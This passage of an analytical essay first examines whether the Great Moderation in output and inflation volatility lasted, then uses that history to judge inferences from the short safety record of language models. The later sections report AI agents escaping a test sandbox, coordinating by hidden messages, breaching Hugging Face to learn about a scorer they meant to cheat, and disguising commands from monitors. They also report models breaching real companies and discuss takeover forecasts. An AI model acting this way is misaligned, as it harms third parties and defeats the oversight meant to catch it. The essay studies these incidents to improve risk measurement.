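| Keep them, and estimate from average absolute deviations | 2.8 |
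| Keep them, and calculate the ordinary standard deviation | 4.9 |

The figure for mid-1954 to 1983 is 4.5. With the ordinary formula, two quarters out of 102 are enough to make the calm years look more turbulent than the years before them. McConnell and Perez Quiros's method, which uses absolute values, still shows a fairly calm economy.

Some researchers drop the worst months of the pandemic from their data, an approach Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song found promising for forecasting with vector autoregressions (VARs). Others keep those months but let the model assign unusually large shocks to them, so that they have little influence on the rest of the estimates. Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri, who proposed a method of this kind, concluded that dropping the extreme months may be acceptable for estimating how the economy normally responds to shocks but greatly understates the uncertainty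 of forecasts.

Whether to include the two pandemic quarters depends on the question. They should be excluded when measuring whether ordinary quarters have become more variable, because a virus and business closures provide no evidence about inventories or the Federal Reserve's policy rule. They have to be included when estimating how badly output can fall. Dropping them and then reporting that the economy is still safe would repeat the mistake of the forecasters who fitted their models only to the calm years.

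Growth after the rebound is also inconclusive. From 2022 to 2024, official figures put quarterly growth at annual rates between about −1 and 5 percent, a range that would not have stood out in the 1990s. But that is only three years of data, and it took seven or eight to establish the original break.

### Inflation after 2021

Steadier inflation, the other half of the Great Moderation, survived 2008 but was later seriously disrupted. American consumer price inflation reached 9.1 percent in June 2022 and fell to around 3 percent by mid-2023, according to Haver Analytics' *The End of Painless Disinflation* (2026). Global inflation peaked at nearly 8 percent in mid-2022, in the worst surge since the 1970s. Most policymakers did not foresee how strong and lasting the surge would be, and they reacted slowly.

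In August 2022, Isabel Schnabel of the European Central Bank's executive board named this period in the title of *Monetary policy and the Great Volatility*. She credited the Great Moderation to both good policy and good luck, and thought that the pandemic and the war in Ukraine could mark a lasting change to larger, more persistent and more frequent shocks. Axios' *The new Jackson Hole consensus* (2022) reported that many others at the Jackson Hole conference saw similar shifts, and that these would make it much harder to keep the economy steady. Schnabel urged central banks to act forcefully to protect price stability, because people might otherwise stop expecting low inflation.

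Larger supply shocks would move the Taylor curve outwards, and no policy could prevent that. Schnabel's forecast is plausible, but she made it within about two months of the peak in American inflation. Inferring from two turbulent years that turbulence will last has the same weakness as the earlier inference of lasting calm from twenty calm years.

Later research somewhat supports the forecast. Forbes, Ha and Kose (2026) find that global shocks, particularly global supply shocks, have gained influence over inflation and interest rates. In *Is Inflation Stuck In A Higher Gear For Good?*, econjared reports the argument that supply-chain trouble, stimulus, the war in Ukraine, tariffs and the war in Iran each looked like a one-off event, but together no longer look like bad luck.

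Other work suggests that the same shock now has a larger effect. Imam and Poghosyan (2026), in *One Global Shock, Many Inflation Paths*, compared 130 economies after the pandemic. Nearly all of them faced the same shocks at about the same time, but inflation lasted much longer in some than in others. A country's past inflation and the rise in its domestic energy prices accounted for most of the difference. They also found that before the pandemic, energy prices had a modest effect on inflation that soon levelled off. Afterwards the effect was larger and kept growing for several quarters, though less so in countries whose central banks had an inflation target.

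Imam and Poghosyan suggest that the low inflation of the Great Moderation was perhaps "the exception, not the rule". Part of their explanation is people's memory of past inflation. When inflation surged, firms and workers in countries used to high inflation quickly built the price increases into wages and other prices. Where inflation had long been low, more people treated the surge as temporary.

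If this is correct, shocks have grown larger and their propagation stronger. In Stock and Watson's simulations, the opposite changes had each steadied inflation by about the same amount in the calm of the 1980s.

The evidence for a lasting change in how shocks spread is still limited, because all 130 economies went through the same surge, which makes it closer to one event than to 130. Large shocks may also spread faster than small ones in any period. *Inflation after the Iran war* (Reis, 2026) uses models in which firms pay a cost to change their prices. These models predict that the latest rise in energy costs will feed into inflation faster than usual, and that monetary policy will be less effective against it. When costs jump, more firms find it worth paying to change their prices. Part of the stronger response after 2020 could therefore disappear when shocks become small again.

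Haver Analytics also reports a stronger link between economic activity and inflation in the United States. Before 2020, a one-standard-deviation rise in a measure of how stretched the economy was went with about 0.4 percentage points more inflation a year later, compared with about 1.7 points since then. A stronger link would also make inflation fall faster as demand cooled, which may have made it easier to bring inflation down from 9.1 percent without the recession many forecasters had expected. Easing supply problems helped too, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Still, unlike in the mid-1980s, when inflation and output became calm together, inflation swung more widely than at any time in the calm years while output stayed fairly steady after 2021.

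### Which claims failed in 2008

The claim that output volatility fell around 1984 has held up. Every test on data that include the Great Recession still finds the break, although Keating and Valcarcel's results make the change look less remarkable outside the United States.

It is still possible to argue that output volatility fell permanently. The claim looked doubtful in 2009, when Clark's volatility estimate had returned to its 1983 level, but much stronger by 2019, after a decade of steady growth. Blanchard and Simon's forecast of longer expansions also held up. The expansion that ended in December 2007 lasted 73 months, and the next lasted 128, the longest on record. Since 2020, the claim has depended on whether two quarters of that year count as part of the low-volatility regime or as an interruption.

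The 2007–09 recession disproved the claim that deep recessions were a thing of the past. Output fell by about 4 percent, and the recession lasted 18 months, compared with an average of 11 for recessions since 1945. One deep recession is enough to refute that claim, whatever follows, whereas a change in the standard deviation takes years of data to confirm or refute. Few economists had said outright that there would be no more deep recessions. More often, people assumed that the next recession would be like the mild ones of 1990–91 and 2001, as the New York Fed's staff largely did in 2007 and 2008.

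Lucas's claim about depressions is harder to judge. The Great Recession was much less severe than the slump of the 1930s, when American output fell by more than a quarter, so a defender can say that policymakers did prevent a depression. But doing so took emergency lending, bank rescues and interest rates close to zero, and unemployment still reached 10 percent. That makes it hard to call the problem solved "for all practical purposes."

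The prediction that inflation would stay steady held through the financial crisis but failed in 2021. It will take several more years of data to establish whether that was a temporary interruption, like the one in the stability of output in 2008, or a lasting change.

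## Reading the short safe record of early language models

A language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can answer questions and write software, and if its developers connect it to other programs, it can carry out tasks on its own. These models came into wide use after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, people have used them for scams, and the models have given many wrong answers, but in nearly four years they have not caused anything that most people would call a catastrophe.

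Some people conclude from the short record of early language models that the technology is safe and will remain so. This conclusion depends on the same four premises as the inference that the economic calm after 1984 would last: that harm was rare, that whatever kept it rare will last, that few everyday harms mean few disasters, and that a good record does not itself raise the risk. The Great Moderation is more useful for judging this reasoning than the usual comparisons of AI with electricity or nuclear technology, because economists drew a similar inference from a much longer and better-measured record, and the outcome is known.

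### Who argues from the record

Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, makes the argument most plainly. It attributes the fading of fears about AI partly to "the lack of ill effects over the past year", during which companies had kept releasing new models. This remark describes a change of mood and is far from a forecast.

The Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy, went further in March 2025 and concluded that governments should respond to problems as they arise. Reviewing a draft report on AI for the governor of California, it found no evidence that the most capable models had transformed threats such as malware and voice cloning. It also gave a separate reason, that nobody can foresee how a new technology will change society, just as regulators in 1975 could not have secured an internet that did not yet exist.

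The post *LLMs seem relatively safe* (2024) based its case on how the models work. Earlier game-playing systems learned by playing against themselves and often developed alien strategies. Language models learn from human writing, which is in limited supply and teaches them human roles and a fair amount of ethics. In the comments, one reader had lowered their estimate of the chance of doom because the feared self-improving AI had not appeared. Another replied that nobody sensible had expected it by then. The second reader was right, because a quiet period is evidence of safety only to the extent that trouble would have been likely by then if AI were dangerous.

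In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely even less on the record. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and regulators hold back the riskiest uses. They want the main defences against misuse to sit outside the models, as email filters do against phishing, and governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover. They also argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no solid basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model. They direct this argument at pessimists, but it applies equally to anyone who infers a low probability from four quiet years.

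In a later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that slow adoption supports their view of jobs but not their view of misuse, because attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their view of misuse relies instead on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers do. They do not expect the transition to be "smooth by default". When disappointment with GPT-5 drew new interest to their work, they called this "strange" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, since their thesis had never depended on one release.

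Developers argue that releasing models gradually gives the public time to adapt and lets companies find and fix faults while the models are still fairly weak. This argument relies more on correcting faults than on the safe record, but it still depends on the lessons from one model carrying over to the next.

### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. The models ran as agents, programs that choose and carry out their own steps, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no open access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found flaws in the service that supplied the sandboxes with software, and used that service to reach the internet and leave messages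 for one another. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had directed them to do so.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

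The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They had already worked out how to get the answer to any task, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they got their answers, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review its cybersecurity tests. It found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that all three models involved had wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

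These cases are good evidence that the models' hacking abilities work on real systems as well as in exercises, as OpenAI (2026) also concluded in its first disclosure. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products, and by 28 July it had found nothing else as severe. The models were taking a hacking test, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their tendency to refuse such work.

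### How low the harm rate was

Statisticians calculate GDP every quarter whether or not anyone is worried about it, but nobody publishes a comparable series for harm from AI. A harm rate is the number of harms divided by the amount of use, and both are poorly known.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists the July breach as incident 1604. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the database valuable but point out that its entries come from news reports, so it reflects what journalists chose to cover. The database also gives a breach by 700 agents a single number, as it would a much smaller incident.

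Estimates of use are rough too. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI (programs that produce text, images and the like) in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Even with a perfect count of harms at work, the number of harms per hour of use would be uncertain by a factor of seven.

Anthropic's review is more useful because it gives the total number of test runs. Fortune (2026) reported that the company found its three incidents among more than 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. With only three cases, the 95 percent range is about one in 16,000 to one in 230,000, assuming every run carried the same risk. If only 1,000 of the runs had a route to the internet, and so could have led to a breach, the rate among those runs was about one in 333.

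The three intrusions in these runs went undetected until July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), though the earliest dated from April. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and had identified all three by the next day. A record can therefore show no incidents because nobody has checked for them.

OpenAI had some of the evidence earlier. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, 68 days before a security alert led the company to investigate. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not learn how significant this was.

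Most of the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so years of safe public use would have included none of that model's behaviour.

### Why harm was rare

As with the fall in volatility, a forecast depends on the cause. Safeguards may have kept harm rare, the models may have been too weak to do much damage, or people may have been lucky. A simple formula shows why the record cannot separate these explanations:

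h = a · s · m

Here h is the chance that a run causes serious harm, a is the chance that it attempts something harmful, s is the chance that the model can succeed, and m is the chance that no safeguard stops it. The record provides evidence only about h.

Suppose that a is one in 1,000, s is one in 10,000 and m is one in 10. One run in 100 million then causes serious harm, so ten million runs have about a 90 percent chance of passing without an incident. If a stronger model raises s to one in 10 while a and m stay the same, the rate rises to one in 100,000, and the next ten million runs produce about 100 incidents.

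Models have quickly become more capable. Six months before the July attack, according to Cotra, the typical publicly known case of cheating involved a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. By July, more than a thousand agents were cooperating on long projects to fool the scorer. The years up to 2025 were probably quiet mainly because models were weak, which was bound to change.

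Models' tendency to attempt harm can also change. The optimism of the 2024 post depended on models being trained mostly to imitate people. A reader objected that this would no longer hold if developers relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. The post's author agreed in principle but doubted that developers were doing so yet. In 2026 OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a reinforcement learning run that contributed to the model behind the attack, and that the training had reinforced it. OpenAI suspects that this made similar behaviour more likely in the hacking test.

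The best evidence for safeguards also comes from OpenAI. After the incident, it measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

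If this is right, the good record of public products is due in large part to something companies can keep doing. But OpenAI ran these checks itself, after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. Future agents may also be better at deceiving monitors. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Cotra's team examined, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. A 100-fold reduction per run is also cancelled out if the number of runs grows 100-fold. A developer's safeguards do not protect against models that others can run without them, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the most capable closed ones.

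Luck is harder to identify, but it probably helped in July. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden much more from human investigators if they had tried.

### Few everyday harms and the risk of a disaster

Most everyday harm from language models consists of false statements, biased decisions and scams, and usually happens one conversation at a time. A disaster could come from a different process, as a financial crisis does when banks that normally act independently all sell at once.

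The agents in the July attack could influence one another. If 1,200 separate agents had each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of joining an attack, the expected number of attackers would have been about one, and 700 would have been practically impossible. But once one agent had found a way out or a stolen password, the others could read about it, and some agents dropped their initial objections after a message from another agent. A developer who had tested agents only in isolation would have learned little about this risk.

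Failures could also spread because many businesses use the same model. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a flaw in a widely used model could be exploited in every product built on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They use this to argue against concentrating AI in a few companies, but it is also a reason a long run of small, scattered faults may be poor evidence about the risk of a large one.

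Four years without an AI catastrophe are even weaker evidence about the rate of such catastrophes than the 96 quiet quarters were about the rate of financial crises. If AI caused a catastrophe once in 20 years on average, the chance of four quiet years would be about 81 percent. At once in 100 years, it would be about 96 percent. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 54 percent.

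The record of these models spans only four years, but it includes an enormous number of conversations. This is good evidence that harms one person and one chatbot could cause together are not common, because common harms would have shown up. We have much less evidence about harms that require many agents working together for days with access to real systems, because there have been few such cases, and developers did not intend some of them to happen.

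Hugging Face's response is better evidence for optimism. Its security team, with help from its own AI agents, detected and stopped the intrusion, which is the kind of defence outside the model that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But surviving one shock is limited evidence about larger ones, as it was after the stock market crash of 1987, and these intruders wanted information about a test.

### How a good record can weaken the checks

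Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to perform reliably in less critical work before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. One that misread its instructions would fail early and not reach that stage. This is a real safeguard, and organisations often behave this way. But it also means that they give a system with a good record more autonomy, in conditions that the record may not cover.

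The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool appeared accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because one of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

Checking can weaken even if everyone follows a sensible rule. Suppose a firm's AI agents take 10,000 actions a month, and the firm accepts up to 20 uncaught errors. If 1 percent of the actions are wrong, there are 100 errors, and the firm has to check 80 percent of all actions. If the error rate falls to 0.25 percent, there are 25 errors, and checking 20 percent is enough. If a new model or a new kind of task then returns the error rate to 1 percent while the firm is still checking 20 percent, 80 errors go uncaught instead of 20. A bank that raises its leverage when markets are quiet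 makes itself vulnerable in the same way.

Competition adds to the pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if a person has to approve every decision, the approval will either become a rubber stamp or lose out to a cheaper, less safe arrangement. They think market forces will limit this because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their argument holds for mistakes the firm pays for but, as in the volatility paradox, not for the harm the firm's failure would do to others.

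The events of 2026 do not establish that a good record caused the lapses. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some protections to measure what the models could do. Its monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. It had checked the sandbox and considered it sound. Complacency might explain the lapses, but so might ordinary gaps in a fast-growing organisation. A direct test would measure whether firms review a smaller share of their agents' actions after long periods without an incident.

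### How far the comparison holds

The economy that produced the record from 1984 to 2007 changed slowly. Its central bank followed much the same policy for two decades, and the same kinds of firms and households produced most of its output. But AI developers replace their models within months. OpenAI began the training runs that led to its attacking model in May and June 2026 and had shut the model away by 28 July. The model was active for less time than the interval between two GDP figures. Much of the record since 2022 therefore comes from models that people no longer use, and that record is a weaker basis for a forecast than the one the economists had.

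Developers also have an advantage over economists because they can rerun their systems under different conditions. Stock and Watson could only simulate the 1990s under the Federal Reserve's old policy, whereas OpenAI could rerun its models with the missing safeguards added. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and helped investigate the attack, wants outsiders to be able to rerun the models too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what this would require, including access to the models and experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how behaviour changes.

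Such tests have a weakness that economic data do not, because models can reason about how they are being tested. The agents in July spent days on what they thought the scorer would reward. A model that behaves well in a test it recognises may behave differently elsewhere.

Declaring a dangerous new regime after one bad summer would also be a mistake. Some economists declared the Great Moderation over in 2009, but growth was then steady for a decade. Anthropic's earliest breach happened in April, but the company disclosed it in July, after OpenAI's case prompted a search. A chart of disclosures would show a sudden jump partly because people had started looking for breaches.

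The conditions were also unusual. Ninety-three percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Hugging Face was an unusually exposed target because it runs untrusted code, as the software developer Martin Alderson noted in a commentary that Willison (2026) discussed.

Cotra draws a much more alarming conclusion, which she presents as her personal view. She wrote that, compared with the simple cheating of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a takeover by AI. She expects that within about six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation of their own inside an AI company. People can check that forecast in early 2027. The 50 percent is harder to assess, because it uses the size of a single jump to estimate how much distance remains. There is no record of the later steps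 she describes, in which agents gain control of the company and then of governments that depend on its systems.

The comparison with 2009 can also mislead, because the financial shocks of 2008 faded, while an ability that developers have built into one model usually appears in the next. The conditions in July may not recur, especially if companies keep their monitors on, but the skills that made the attack possible will probably become more common. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach a similar level soon.

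### What to count

Better data could settle some of these questions. The most useful would be a count of incidents per unit of use, such as per thousand hours of agent activity, with the following recorded for each group of runs:

- how capable the model was, measured on a standard set of tests
- how long it could act, and with what access, before a person checked its work
- which safeguards were switched on
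- whether agents could communicate with one another
- how many runs someone had actually searched for incidents, and how thoroughly

Incident rates could separate these explanations. If incidents per hour stay level as models become more capable, the early record is a fair guide to the later one. If they rise with capability while safeguards stay the same, the early record was safe mostly because the models were weak. If they rise only where people have reduced their checking, the problem is closer to the one Minsky described, in which a calm period leads people to take more risks.

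The count should include near misses, because they are more common than disasters and provide evidence sooner. METR also wants investigators to search training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. Such a search might have revealed the agents' message boards in May, before any of them reached Hugging Face.

Even good incident counts are of limited use when models change so fast. To show with 95 percent confidence that serious incidents occur in fewer than one run in a million, a developer needs about three million runs without one, all by models of similar ability under similar conditions. Anthropic's 141,000 runs would be too few even if none had included a serious incident, since they are less than a twentieth of that number.
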